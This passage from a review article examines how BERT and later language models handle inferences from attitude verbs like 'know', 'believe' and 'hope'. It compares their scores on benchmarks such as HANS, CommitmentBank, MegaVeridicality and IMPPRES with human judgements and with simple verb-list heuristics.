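| yes | yes | entailment | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
| yes | no | non-entailment | 0% | 8.9% | 98.8% |
| no | yes | non-entailment | 100% | 100% | 44.9% |
| no | no | non-entailment | 100% | 100% | 99.6% |

BERT's scores are almost exactly those of a program that answers "entailment" after one list of verbs and "non-entailment" after the other. The mistakes in the second row are extreme. In one of its items, the premise is that someone remembers that a cat was playing with a device, and the hypothesis is that a boy was playing in the mud. BERT still scored 77% overall, because the verb rule alone gets 75%.

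The training data could have taught it this rule. Whenever a training item contained an attitude verb, the hypothesis repeated the embedded claim, so the verb alone determined the answer. Yanaka and colleagues concluded that the models judged a chain by its similarity to the verb items in their training data instead of combining the two steps. Varying the main clause, for example with "some economists" instead of "someone", did not help, and neither did reversing the answers to a tenth of the verb items.

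They then added some complete chains to the training data, one verb at a time. After four verbs, BERT answered the whole test set correctly. But the models also improved when the researchers left out the separate training on the second step, from "boy" to "kid". Yanaka and colleagues took this as further evidence that the models were matching patterns instead of combining steps. But BERT, at least, could have learned that a boy is a kid from the ordinary text it was trained on beforehand.

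People did badly in the third row. When told that someone believed a man was jumping off a low wall, they mostly accepted that a man was jumping a wall. BERT matched the official answers perfectly there, which made it less like a human reader in that respect.

Fu and Frank (2023) used the same thirty verbs in *SETI*, a benchmark that varies which combinations a model sees in training. In one of its harder tasks, the training data contained only two kinds of chain, those where both steps hold and those where neither does. The test contained only chains where one step holds and the other fails, so the right answer was always "non-entailment". Four rules fit the training data equally well:

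| Answer "entailment" if | "Realized", hypothesis doesn't follow | "Hoped", hypothesis follows | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| the verb guarantees the claim | wrong | right | 50% |
| the hypothesis follows from the claim | right | wrong | 50% |
| either of these is true | wrong | wrong | 0% |
| both are true | right | right | 100% |

All six models that Fu and Frank tested, including BERT, scored about 50%, which a model could get by relying on either cue alone or by guessing. Nothing in the training data favored the correct rule over the others. When Fu and Frank then gave the models two examples of the missing kinds, most improved drastically, though BERT needed more examples. In another task, the models scored 100% on "hoped" chains, but the verb rule was enough to do this because such verbs had appeared in the training data only with the answer "non-entailment".

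### Contrast sets and scoring by group

Templates give a researcher control, but their sentences are repetitive and unlike most real text. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed an alternative in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. Experts slightly edit an item from an existing test, usually so that the right answer changes. The original and its edited versions form a contrast set. Since most of the wording stays the same, any misleading cue in the original probably remains but now points to the wrong answer.

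The researchers did this for ten datasets. On questions about numbers in a passage, a leading model's score fell from 79.9 on the original test to 54.2 on the edited items. On yes-or-no reading questions, accuracy fell from 86.1% to 71.1%. The researchers also checked how people did on four of the datasets. People did about as well on the edited items as on the originals in three of them, and scored about seven points lower in the fourth.

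The researchers also gave credit for a contrast set only if the model answered every item in it correctly, which it did for 59% of the sets of yes-or-no questions. This scoring penalizes models that ignore the edit. If two items differ only in "knows" and "believes" and have opposite correct answers, a model that answers both the same way gets half the items right but none of the pairs. A model that guesses at random also gets half the items right on average, but it gets a quarter of the pairs.

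Group scores depend heavily on accuracy, as Johnson and Marasović (2023) point out in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* Suppose a test has n pairs and a model gets a of the 2n items right. The number of pairs it gets completely right, c, must then satisfy:

max(0, a − n) ≤ c ≤ a/2

With 100 pairs and 150 right answers, c can be anything from 50 to 75. Johnson and Marasović suggest comparing the actual figure with the one expected if the right answers were spread at random among the items. They applied this to two of the 2020 results that had looked alike. A reading comprehension model got 17.6% of its pairs right, and a program that analyses grammar got 17.3%. The reading model was about 40% accurate, so a random spread would give about 16% of pairs, slightly below its actual result. The grammar program was about 55% accurate, so a random spread would give about 31%. It did far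 worse because, as Gardner and colleagues explain, it favoured one analysis of each phrase and seldom changed it when the content changed.

For attitude verbs, how items are grouped matters as much as how they are scored. A program that looks verbs up in a list gets every know/believe pair right. But if each group contains one item from each row of Yanaka and colleagues' table, the same program gets 75% of the items right and no group entirely right. BERT could have got at most 8.9% of such groups entirely right, because each would include an item from the row where it scored lowest.

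CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapts ideas from software testing. It has three types of test. The first uses simple items with known answers, often built from templates. The second makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as replacing one city's name with another. The third makes a change that should shift the answer in a known direction.

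Some of their tests are closely related to belief. They had five programs classify short texts about airlines as positive or negative. On sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", three commercial services failed 90% to 100% of the time and BERT failed 85% of the time. RoBERTa, a later version of BERT with more training, failed 7% of the time. When a sentence contrasted the writer's opinion with other people's, as in "Some people think you are excellent, but I think you are nasty", failure rates ranged from 30% to 68%. BERT and RoBERTa had scored 93% and 95% on a standard test of the same task.

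### Large language models on the same sets

In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024), Yuan, Zhao and colleagues gave HANS items to eight language models. Unlike the earlier models, these answered from a prompt, without first training on MultiNLI for the task. The table gives accuracy on entailed items, where the heuristic is right, and then on non-entailed items.

| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
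|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97% / 100% | 96% / 74% | 97% / 80% |
| Gemini-Pro | 81% / 98% | 89% / 49% | 78% / 47% |
| Llama 2 13B | 99% / 42% | 100% / 6% | 96% / 1% |
| Mistral 7B | 54% / 96% | 58% / 74% | 49% / 76% |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models consistently favoured "entailment". That describes Llama 2 well, but Mistral leaned toward non-entailment on all three heuristics, and GPT-4 made no errors on the non-entailed overlap items.

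The prompt also had a large effect on scores. When the researchers added three solved examples from MultiNLI, GPT-3.5's accuracy on non-entailed overlap items fell from 84% to 39%, while its accuracy on entailed ones rose from 70% to 93%. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its score on non-entailed constituent items from 80% to 94%, but lowered it on subsequence items from 74% to 61%. All eight models date from 2023, and far more capable ones have since replaced them, so these results don't show how well current systems perform.

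The evidence on whether larger models do better is mixed. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, a 2023 paper on syntax, cites a comparison in which GPT-3 and the much smaller RoBERTa scored similarly on HANS after training on MultiNLI. The 2022 paper on lexical overlap reached the more hopeful conclusion stated in its title. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models tended to do better on inferences from metaphors when the two sentences shared more words. But they also tended to do better when the sentences were shorter, so overlap may not be the cause.

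### Does failing the test mean using the heuristic?

Researchers often treat a low HANS score as a sign that a model uses the heuristics. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025), for example, states that poor performance means a model is "likely using these heuristics". This is a reasonable first guess, but several other things could produce the same scores.

A general tendency to answer "entailment" to sentences like those in HANS could also explain the models' errors. The models did not give that answer to everything, or they would have scored about a third on MultiNLI. But HANS sentences are short and formulaic and often mention senators and bankers, and any of these features might have triggered the answer. HANS can't separate their effect from that of word overlap, because every hypothesis consists of words from its premise, whether or not it follows. Testing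 whether overlap is responsible would require items in the same style whose hypotheses use new words.

A different heuristic could also lead models to answer "entailment" on HANS. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) describes models that received only graphs of who did what to whom. They leaned towards "entailment" even more than models that read the text. A graph contains no strings of words, so these models can't have been following the subsequence heuristic as McCoy and colleagues define it. The paper suggests that they compared the labels in the two graphs instead. In the original study, there is little doubt about the cause of the errors only for the model that ignored word order, because it had no information to distinguish "The judge called the lawyer" from "The lawyer called the judge".

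A model might also lack the grammatical knowledge an item requires, or have it and not apply it. McCoy and colleagues favour the second explanation for BERT, because it did well elsewhere on a task that requires telling subjects from objects. They think MultiNLI provided too little training signal for BERT to use that knowledge for inference. Similarly, a model that infers from "Ann believes" that the belief is true may lack the knowledge that beliefs can be false, or have it and not use it when labelling sentence pairs.

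Chance in training also affects scores on these challenge sets. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the training items and the starting values of the small final layer that picks the label. All 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI, but they ranged from 0% to 66% on the subject-object swaps and from 2% to 42% on clauses under verbs like "said". The 22% in the original study was therefore one result from a wide range, and a difference of ten or twenty points between two models may be due to chance unless the researchers trained each model several times. *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for finding shortcuts and training models to avoid them, reports that it raised BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed overlap items from 10% to 54%, but the standard deviation across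 three runs was still 19 points.

A model may also avoid the heuristic without understanding the sentences. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) compared many trained models and found that those with higher accuracy on the non-entailed items of HANS tended to have lower accuracy on the entailed ones. Models that resisted the constituent heuristic also tended to do worse on ordinary MultiNLI items. The paper suggests that these models had probably not learned enough grammar to recognise a constituent.

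## Comparisons with human judgements of what verbs imply

A test builder who takes gold answers from a list of verbs may mark ordinary readers wrong. On Yanaka and colleagues' items, most people took what someone "believed" to be true, and they scored 44.9%. Yanaka and colleagues call these judgements incorrect. Other researchers ask people what follows from a sentence and use their judgements as the gold answers for a model.

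### Two views of the right answer

Under the sentence-meaning view of NLI, the gold answer includes only what the words guarantee. The main argument for this view is that it separates reports from facts. A witness who believes that a door was locked may be wrong, so a reader who treats the belief as a fact is mistaken, even if most readers do the same. The standard also doesn't depend on who labels the data.

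The speaker-meaning view also includes what a listener would naturally infer. Someone who says "He did not refuse to speak" usually wants to convey that he spoke, and a listener who draws no conclusion has missed what the speaker meant. Ross and Pavlick take this view, holding that a model understands veridicality if it consistently makes the inferences that people make in context. The drawback is that any mistake most readers make counts as the right answer.

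The choice of view changes the labels. FactBank, a 2009 collection of news sentences, follows the sentence-meaning view. Its annotators were trained in linguistics and told to ignore world knowledge and the surrounding text. They labeled events reported with "say" as neutral, since people can say false things. Two other teams later gave some of the same sentences and minimal guidelines to crowd workers, who often labeled those events as facts.

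Ziembicki, Wróblewska and Seweryn (2022), in *Polish Natural Language Inference and Factivity*, also prefer expert judgements. They labeled 2,432 sentence pairs from a collection of Polish texts, and they state that they want models to predict "real semantic relations", not what people judge to follow. But an expert's label can also differ from the verb's signature. In one example, a speaker says that without the smell of medicines you would think a room was just a normal one. "Think" doesn't imply that the claim after it is true or false, yet they label the pair a contradiction because the whole sentence conveys that the room was not normal. A gold answer from a verb lexicon can therefore be wrong when judged against expert labels as well as crowd labels.

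### What readers inferred from 137 verbs

Ross and Pavlick took 1,498 sentences from MultiNLI, covering 137 combinations of a verb with "to" or "that". They made a negated version of each sentence and asked three crowd workers to rate whether the embedded claim was true, given each version, on a scale from −2 (definitely not true) to 2 (definitely true). The table gives average ratings for four of the sentences.

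| Sentence | Signature | Affirmed | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| The GAO has indicated that it is unwilling to compromise | o/o | 1.7 | −1.0 |
| Most visitors prefer to linger in Formentera | o/o | 1.3 | −1.3 |
| Everyone knows that the CPI is the most accurate | +/+ | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| I know that I was born to succeed | +/+ | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The verbs "indicate" and "prefer" have the signature o/o, meaning that neither an affirmative nor a negative sentence implies whether the embedded claim is true. But readers took the claim as true when the sentence was affirmative and false when it was negative, as if the verbs were +/−. Ross and Pavlick found the same tendency across the o/o verbs, including "think that" and "want to", and call it a veridicality bias.

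Neg-raising may be part of the explanation for the negated sentences. In neg-raising, a reader takes "Ann doesn't think that the bridge is closed" to mean that Ann thinks it is not closed. *The lexical and grammatical sources of neg-raising inferences* (2019) notes that this reading occurs with particular verbs but also varies with context, such as who the subject is. A reader who makes this inference and trusts Ann will conclude that the bridge is open.

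"Bias" may be too harsh a word for some of these ratings. The GAO, an agency of the US Congress, is in a good position to know whether it is willing to compromise, so its indication is strong evidence. A rating of 1 on this scale can mean "probably true", so someone can give that rating and still think the sentence doesn't guarantee the claim. An NLI label of "entailment" would not distinguish between a claim that is probably true and one that is guaranteed.

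Ross and Pavlick then measured how well the signatures predicted the ratings. A verb's signature explained about 11% of the variation, while the verb's identity explained about 72%. The second figure could not have been lower than the first, because each verb has only one signature in their dictionary. The dictionary is also coarse, with 93 of the 137 verbs in the o/o class, including "doubt that", "pretend to" and "prove that".

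Ross and Pavlick conclude that readers rely heavily on context. Ratings for the same verb did vary, as the two "know" sentences show. But the 72% also means that the average rating for each verb is enough to predict most of the variation in ratings. The signatures did badly largely because they are a poor summary of how readers treat each verb.

A claim can also get a middling average rating either because every reader is half convinced or because half the readers take the verb as factive and the other half do not. Grove and White, in *Factivity, presupposition projection, and the role of discrete knowledge*, built statistical models of both possibilities and fitted them to existing ratings. The models in which a verb either is or isn't factive on a given occasion fitted better, according to *Are There Factive Predicates?*, an online summary of related work by Degen and Tonhauser. Graded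 averages are therefore compatible with a sharp distinction in the verb's meaning.

### BERT on the same sentences

Ross and Pavlick trained BERT on MultiNLI, leaving out the sentences they used in the test. To score its labels, they divided the human rating scale into three equal parts. An average rating above about 0.67 counted as entailment, and one below −0.67 counted as contradiction.

| Signature | Example | Accuracy, affirmed | Accuracy, negated |
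|---|---|---|---|
| +/+ | know that | 62% | 29% |
| +/− | manage to | 57% | 73% |
| −/o | refuse to | 93% | 2% |
| o/o | hope to | 21% | 44% |
| All eight signatures | | 34% | 44% |

Guessing would get about a third right. The correlations are more favorable to BERT. A correlation of 1 would mean that BERT ranked the sentences exactly as people did, and 0 would mean no relation. For affirmed sentences, BERT reached 0.63, while a single rater's correlation with the other two averaged 0.78. For negated sentences, the figures were 0.57 and 0.74.

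BERT's rankings were therefore fairly similar to people's, but its answers were too extreme. People used the whole scale, whereas in affirmed sentences BERT nearly always gave one label a probability of more than 99%. After verbs that leave the claim open, that label was usually "entailment", even where people only leaned towards believing the claim.

Ross and Pavlick also tested whether BERT was reacting only to the presence of a verb. They inserted each verb into sentences that had not contained it, sometimes as the main verb and sometimes inside the embedded claim. They then measured the distance between BERT's predictions for these new sentences and its usual predictions for that verb, and between the new predictions and those for the original sentences. A distance of 0 means that the two sets of predictions had the same distribution.

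| "Forget to" or "fail to" inserted in affirmed sentences | Distance from usual predictions for the verb | Distance from predictions for the original sentences |
|---|---|---|
| As the main verb | 0.04 | 1.32 |
| Inside the embedded claim | 1.36 | 0.04 |

BERT's answers changed when "forget to" was the main verb, as they should, and stayed almost the same when it appeared inside the claim, where it should make no difference. The contrast was weaker for most other verbs, and in negated sentences BERT reacted somewhat to a verb in the wrong place. BERT also distinguished "to" from "that" after the same verb. It had therefore learned more than to match individual words to answers, although a rule about verbs in particular grammatical positions would produce the same results.

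### Sentences without content

When readers accept that the GAO is unwilling to compromise, they may be relying on the verb or on what they know about government agencies. *Lexicosyntactic Inference in Neural Models* (White, Rudinger and colleagues, 2018) removed the second possibility by using sentences with generic wording, such as "Someone knew that a particular thing happened", followed by the question "Did that thing happen?" The dataset, MegaVeridicality, has 3,938 sentences covering English verbs that take a clause, in nine constructions, affirmed and negated. Ten people answered "yes", "maybe or maybe not" or "no" for each sentence.

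The veridicality bias remained. Jiang and de Marneffe later put the answers on a scale from −3 to 3, and "A particular person didn't refuse to do a particular thing" scored 2.1. "Refuse to" has an o under negation, meaning that the sentence doesn't entail that the person did the thing or that they didn't. Only the wording suggests that they did, so the bias can't come only from readers' knowledge of particular people and events.

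White and colleagues used the dataset to test three neural networks that they had trained to predict whether events in a text happened. The networks were of a type older than BERT. As a control, they replaced the verb in each sentence with a placeholder. This made no significant difference for two of the three networks.

The largest errors suggest that the networks relied on whether a sentence contained "not". People were sure that nothing had happened if someone "faked that something happened" (−3.15), but the combined networks predicted 0.86. For "Someone didn't hesitate to do something", people gave 1.86 and the networks −0.92. The networks often failed when a sentence without "not" implied that something didn't happen, or a sentence with "not" implied that it did. These errors are the opposite of those a lexical heuristic such as "knows, therefore yes" would produce, since paying more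 attention to the verb would have corrected them.

### Verbs in real conversations and stories

CommitmentBank, by contrast, keeps the context. Marie-Catherine de Marneffe, Mandy Simons and Judith Tonhauser published it in 2019. It contains 1,200 passages from newspapers, fiction and telephone calls. Each passage ends in a sentence with an attitude verb under a negation, a question, a modal such as "might", or an "if". At least eight people rated each passage for how certain the speaker was of the embedded claim, from −3 (certain it is false) to 3 (certain it is true).

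Factive verbs hardly stood out in these settings, although they should have, since only claims that project should still be implied there. *Measuring Bias and Agreement in Large Language Model Presupposition Judgments* (Atwell, Simons and Alikhani, 2025) summarises the dataset and describes factivity as a very weak predictor of the ratings. Claims after some supposedly non-factive verbs projected more often than those after "know".

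In *Evaluating BERT for natural language inference*, Jiang and de Marneffe (2019) turned the passages into an NLI test by using the embedded claim as the hypothesis. They kept the 556 items on which at least 80% of the ratings fell in the same range: 251 entailments, 268 contradictions and only 37 neutral items. Because the hypotheses came from the passages, crowd workers could not leave clues in them, but the premises still contained some. "Uh" and "I mean" were signs of contradiction, because 80% of the contradictions in the training data came from telephone calls.

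To see how far simple rules could go, they wrote five:

1. If the verb is under a modal, answer "entailment".
2. If the passage has "I don't think", "I don't know" or "I don't believe", answer "contradiction".
3. If the verb is factive, answer "entailment".
4. If the verb is under a negation, answer "contradiction".
5. Otherwise, answer "neutral".

The table also gives F1, a score that combines how many of a label's items a model finds with how often it is right when it uses that label.

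| | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Five rules | 81.2% | 71.3 |
| BERT, trained on MultiNLI | 77.6% | 66.7 |
| BERT, trained on CommitmentBank | 85.2% | 81.2 |
| BERT, trained on both | 91.2% | 85.3 |
| People | 98.9% | 95.8 |

The rules outperformed BERT until BERT was trained on CommitmentBank itself. The best version of BERT scored 89.4 on the 203 test items that the rules got right, but 68.5 on the 47 that the rules got wrong. This version gave the same answer as the rules 80% of the time. In one item that both got wrong, a narrator says that nobody realized he was not human, and that maybe they really thought he was Franz Kafka. The rules give "entailment" because of the word "maybe", although the passage makes clear that he was not Kafka.

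The remaining gap to human performance is hard to interpret. Jiang and de Marneffe discarded items on which readers disagreed, which made the gold answers more reliable but removed more than half the passages. Only 16 neutral items remained in the test, so a few answers can change the F1 score considerably.

### High scores from surface patterns

Jiang and de Marneffe (2021) studied why "he thinks he knows better than the doctors" suggests that he doesn't. They tested BERT on seven datasets, including FactBank, CommitmentBank, MegaVeridicality and Ross and Pavlick's sentences. This time BERT predicted the rating itself, on a scale from −3 to 3. Its best correlations with the gold ratings were between 0.86 and 0.91 on six of the datasets and 0.57 on the seventh.

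These scores depended on training with each dataset's own examples. BERT's correlation was 0.89 on CommitmentBank and 0.88 on MegaVeridicality when its training included examples from those datasets, but 0.59 and 0.60 when it trained only on four datasets of general text.

Jiang and de Marneffe next worked out what someone would predict from surface patterns alone. For Ross and Pavlick's sentences, this was the average rating of training items with the same verb, construction and polarity. The further people's ratings were from this average, the larger BERT's errors tended to be. BERT also gave similar answers to sentences that shared these three features. The variance of its predictions within such groups was 0.19, against 0.64 for the human ratings. Some of the human variance is probably noise, since each rating is an average of only three people, but BERT missed clear differences too:

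| What the sentence says | People | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker was convinced that the alarm was given while Mrs. Cavendish was in the room | 1.5 | 1.13 |
| The speaker was convinced that some people would turn up in Soho, "but it appears I was mistaken" | −2 | 0.98 |
| Jon did not see that they were hard pressed | −2 | 1.45 |
| The speaker does "not believe" it is boastful to say that very few needed amendment | 2.3 | −1.94 |

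In the second sentence, the speaker says outright that the belief was false, but BERT gave nearly the same answer as for the first. In the fourth, "not believe" applies to the boasting, but BERT appears to have applied it to the claim about amendments. The verb alone is also misleading in the sentence about the mother who "could hardly believe" that she had a daughter old enough for university.

The paper's title says that BERT "fails on pragmatics", meaning inferences that depend on context and on what speakers are trying to do. Its error analysis supports this for CommitmentBank but only partly for Ross and Pavlick's sentences. Two annotators examined the worst tenth of BERT's errors on each:

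| Source of the correct answer | CommitmentBank | Ross and Pavlick's sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Surrounding context | 34 (62%) | 29 (12%) |
| The verb's signature | 12 (22%) | 88 (35%) |
| How likely the event was anyway | 5 (9%) | 32 (13%) |
| Other features of the sentence or discourse | 2 (4%) | 68 (27%) |
| None: the human rating was probably wrong | 2 (4%) | 33 (13%) |
| Total | 55 | 250 |

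In the 88 cases, the signature would have given the right answer but BERT got it wrong. One was "He did not see that Manning had glanced at him", which people rated 2 and BERT rated 0.47. The training sentences with "not see" had ratings from −2 to 2, and BERT seems to have predicted a value near their average.

In FactBank, 44% of BERT's errors were on events reported with verbs like "say", which experts had labeled neutral but BERT classified as facts. BERT had also trained on crowd ratings, and crowd workers often judge such events to be facts too. The same answer would have been correct in a dataset with their labels.

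### Agreeing with people and avoiding word rules

A model can match human readers by looking only at the verb if it has the average human rating for each verb instead of a list of signatures. BERT's correlation of 0.87 on Ross and Pavlick's sentences means that it explains about 76% of the variation in the ratings, only slightly more than the 72% that the verb alone explained. The comparison is rough, because Jiang and de Marneffe dropped some of the sentences and tested BERT on ones it had not seen. Still, a high correlation with human ratings on this dataset is weak evidence that a model uses anything beyond the verb.

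The two standards allow four combinations. The table shows how each would apply to a sentence like "Ann believes that the bridge is closed", if readers generally conclude from it that the bridge is closed.

| Way of answering | Answer | Agrees with most readers | Uses more than the verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of signatures | can't tell | no | no |
| List of average human ratings | probably closed | yes | no |
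| Strict reading of the whole passage | can't tell | no | yes |
| Ordinary reading of the whole passage | probably closed | yes | yes |

Neither answer shows which method produced it. Comparing sentences that share a verb, construction and polarity is more informative, because both lists would treat them alike. The two "convinced" sentences are such a pair. A strict reader and an ordinary one would both notice "it appears I was mistaken".

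People also react to single words. For example, the word "thinks" makes them more likely to attribute a mistaken belief. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* reports that the size of this effect in people fell almost exactly in the middle of the range for 41 language models. A model without this effect might be more logical, but it would be less like a human reader.

### Newer language models

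Atwell and colleagues tested six language models with public weights on CommitmentBank and MegaVeridicality. When the prompt included the surrounding passage and a few solved examples, the best correlation with human judgements on CommitmentBank was 0.79. On MegaVeridicality, the correlations depended heavily on the examples, ranging from 0.05 to 0.55 without them and from 0.10 to 0.82 with them. All six models agreed with people less on factive verbs than on non-factive ones. A correlation measures only whether a model ranks sentences as people do, so these figures don't show whether the models still exaggerate the veridicality bias.

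In a separate test on an older model, GPT-3, Atwell and colleagues replaced "someone" in MegaVeridicality with "a man" or "a woman". The change should not affect what the verb implies, but GPT-3's correlation with the original human ratings fell from 0.43 to 0.14 for "a man" and 0.10 for "a woman".

In *Are explicit belief representations necessary?*, Pan and Bergen (2025) compared ratings from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o with existing human ratings for 20 verbs in questions. In one item, Paul asks, "Does John know that Julian dances salsa?", and the model rates from 0 to 1 whether Paul is certain that Julian dances salsa. A background fact makes the claim more likely (Julian is Cuban) or less likely (Julian is German).

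With "know", GPT-4's ratings of the speaker's certainty matched people's on average, while GPT-3.5's were 0.28 lower and GPT-4o's 0.12 lower. With "think", all three models' ratings were 0.16 to 0.25 lower than people's, whereas BERT had too often treated claims after "think" as true. These results can't show a trend, because BERT's task was about the facts rather than a speaker's certainty. When the background made a claim unlikely, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o gave low ratings to almost every verb except "know" and "annoyed". The background affected these ratings more than the verb did, which a lexical heuristic would not produce.

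Pan and Bergen also tested a small mathematical model that explicitly represents what a speaker believes and how a listener would infer it. This model predicted the human ratings for "know" and "think" better than any of the three language models. They suggest that human-like inferences may require explicit representations of belief. However, the mathematical model had an advantage because Pan had fitted three of its settings to human ratings of these verbs in earlier work. GPT-4 no longer reproduced the differences between verbs when Pan and Bergen asked whether Paul "believes" the claim instead of whether he is "certain" of it.

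Some recent evaluations reward knowledge of verb classes. Cong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of CCL25-Eval Task 4*, describe a competition in which language models judged whether claims embedded in Chinese sentences were true. Li, Yang and Hu (2025), in *System Report for Task 4 of CCL25-Eval*, gave their models lists of verb types and combined several models' votes. Their system scored 0.9351 and came third among the entries that used no extra training. The score alone can't show how much the lists helped or whether the models worked out the verbs' implications for themselves.

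FactBank can also test whether a model separates the author's view from other people's. If an article reports that a company said it is phasing out some routers, the phase-out is true according to the company and unknown according to the author. Murzaku and Rambow (2025), in *Zero-Shot Belief*, asked seven language models to identify whose view of each event a sentence reported and how certain that source was. Scores were highest when a separate program first found the events and the models received its list. The best F1 was then 78.9 for authors' views but only 25.3 for the views of people and organisations mentioned in the text.

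The second score is not clear evidence of a serious failure to track beliefs, because a model got credit only if the event, the source and the label were all correct. Murzaku and Rambow sorted the errors behind the 25.3, which DeepSeek R1 scored using the separate program's list of events. The source was wrong in 123 cases. Another 77 errors were missing events and 73 were events that FactBank did not list, and these may be due to the program that found the events, not to R1. The label was the problem in only 53 cases. These included the familiar error of marking events as true or probable when FactBank had them as unknown, as with the purchase in "Mary offered to buy an apple".

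## Tests whose answers come from semantic theory or logic

Readers disagree about many sentences, and collecting their judgements takes time. A researcher who accepts a theory of what words mean can derive the gold answer from the theory instead. For example, "realize" is factive, so "She realized that X" implies X for every X. The researcher can replace X with hundreds of claims, including claims about people and things that don't exist. A program can also use logic to derive gold answers about who knows what after a series of announcements.

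### Presupposition tests from templates

A presupposition trigger is a word or construction that carries a presupposition. Factive verbs are triggers, and so are possessives, since "Jo's cat yawned" takes for granted that Jo has a cat. In *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?*, Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) generated IMPPRES, a dataset that includes thousands of sentence pairs built on such triggers. Their templates turn "Jo's cat yawned" into a denial, a question, a possibility and an if-clause, and the presupposition should survive in all four. The correct label is therefore entailment for the hypothesis "Jo has a cat", contradiction for "Jo doesn't have a cat", and neutral for "Amy has a cat".

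BERT, trained on MultiNLI, reliably recognised the presuppositions of some triggers, including possessives and "only", although its training data contained almost no clear examples. Kabbara and Cheung (2022) then altered IMPPRES items in *Investigating the Performance of Transformer-Based NLI Models on Presuppositional Inferences* and concluded that such models exploit structural and lexical cues. According to a summary in *ChatGPT for President! Presupposed content in politicians versus GPT-generated texts* (2025), when they removed the trigger, models wrongly inferred "Rose has a drawing" from "Rose stunned the audience". The models also recognised contradictions less well when the words "no one" were missing.

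### The same claim after "happy that" and "hope"

In *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2023) tested whether language models account for how a verb affects the claim after it. One of their premises was "Crown Princess Mary of Denmark has given birth to a healthy baby boy", which implies that someone has given birth to a healthy baby boy. They put each of 100 such premises after each of 23 presupposition triggers, mostly factives such as "We are happy that", which preserve the inference, and after each of 23 non-factives such as "I hope", which make the right answer neutral. Since every premise appeared with every opening, a model could not work out the answer from the names or nouns alone.

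The table shows how often people and models answered "entailment". The researchers used the March and June 2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

| | Premise alone | After a trigger | After a non-factive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| People | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 39% | 65% | 51% |
| ChatGPT, March | 53% | 72% | 57% |
| ChatGPT, June | 9% | 6% | 4% |
| GPT-4, March | 84% | 90% | 55% |
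| GPT-4, June | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Llama 2 70B | 31% | 32% | 30% |

A program with a list of verbs would match the people's answers exactly in the last two columns. Most of the models hardly distinguished "We are happy that" from "I hope", so their main fault was too little use of word cues rather than too much. GPT-3.5 and the March version of ChatGPT answered "entailment" more often after either opening than without one.

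Items whose conclusion never follows support the same interpretation. For example, "They are aware that Susan made a dress for Jill" doesn't imply that she made a long dress. ChatGPT (March) accepted such conclusions 37% of the time when the premise had no opening, and 53% of the time after either a trigger or a non-factive. If it were following the rule "aware, therefore yes", only the triggers should have raised the figure.

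GPT-4 took more account of the verb in some inferences than in others. In the table, the June version accepted almost everything after "I hope", but it did better on inferences that drop a detail, such as from "blue and purple pansies" to "pansies". On those, it answered "entailment" 71% of the time after triggers and 44% after non-factives. The researchers also tested adverbs like "allegedly" and "supposedly", which leave a claim open. Llama 2 treated 90% of these claims as established, and the June GPT-4 did so for 61%.

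The human scores are surprising because Yanaka and colleagues found that most people accepted what someone "believed" as true. Basmov and colleagues used five crowd workers who had done well on their earlier tasks, and illustrated the three labels with examples, which may explain why the workers applied the stricter standard so consistently.

Asking the March ChatGPT to reason step by step raised its accuracy on the non-factive items in the table from 40% to 99%. But with the same prompt it also answered "neutral" to 90% of the premises alone and 91% of those after a trigger, where "neutral" is wrong. Basmov and colleagues read 55 of its written explanations and found that some mentioned the opening words, but none based the answer on them. Given "It was reported that every alien used some quarters", the model correctly declined to conclude that every alien used coins. However, it explained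 that the conclusion didn't specify which coins, when the correct reason is that reports can be false.

### Invented facts

A model can judge a claim about Denmark's royal family partly from memory. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024), in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, removed that possibility by inventing the subjects of their claims. They took 50 simple questions that ChatGPT could answer from memory and made three versions of each:

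| Version | Text | Question |
|---|---|---|
| True | Mary Wollstonecraft fought for women's rights | What did Mary Wollstonecraft fight for? |
| False | Mary Wollstonecraft fought for immigrants' rights | What did Mary Wollstonecraft fight for? |
| Invented | The Zogloxians fought for women's rights | What did the Zogloxians fight for? |

GPT-4, Llama 2 70B, Mixtral and two versions of GPT-3.5 had to answer from the text or return "None". All did almost perfectly on the true and invented versions. On the false versions, GPT-3.5 scored below 70 out of 100, and so did GPT-4 with one of two prompts. Most of these errors were refusals to answer, so a test built from false facts would have underestimated how well the models read.

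The researchers next changed the text so that it no longer answered the question, along these lines:

- The Zogloxians did not fight for women's rights.
- It is unlikely that the Zogloxians fought for women's rights.
- The Zogloxians might have fought for women's rights.
- If the Zogloxians had fought for women's rights, their society might have become more equal.
- If their society had been progressive, the Zogloxians would have fought for women's rights.

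The right response was now always "None". Most models handled the plain negation well, and most did worse on "unlikely". All the models did much worse on "might" and on the conditionals. Basmov and colleagues found that in 95% of its errors on these texts, ChatGPT had answered as if the qualifying words were absent.

Some of these errors may be less serious than they look. The question "What did the Zogloxians fight for?" assumes that they fought for something, and the required format did not allow an answer like "women's rights, possibly". Even a reader who understood "might" perfectly could feel pushed to give the only candidate in the text.

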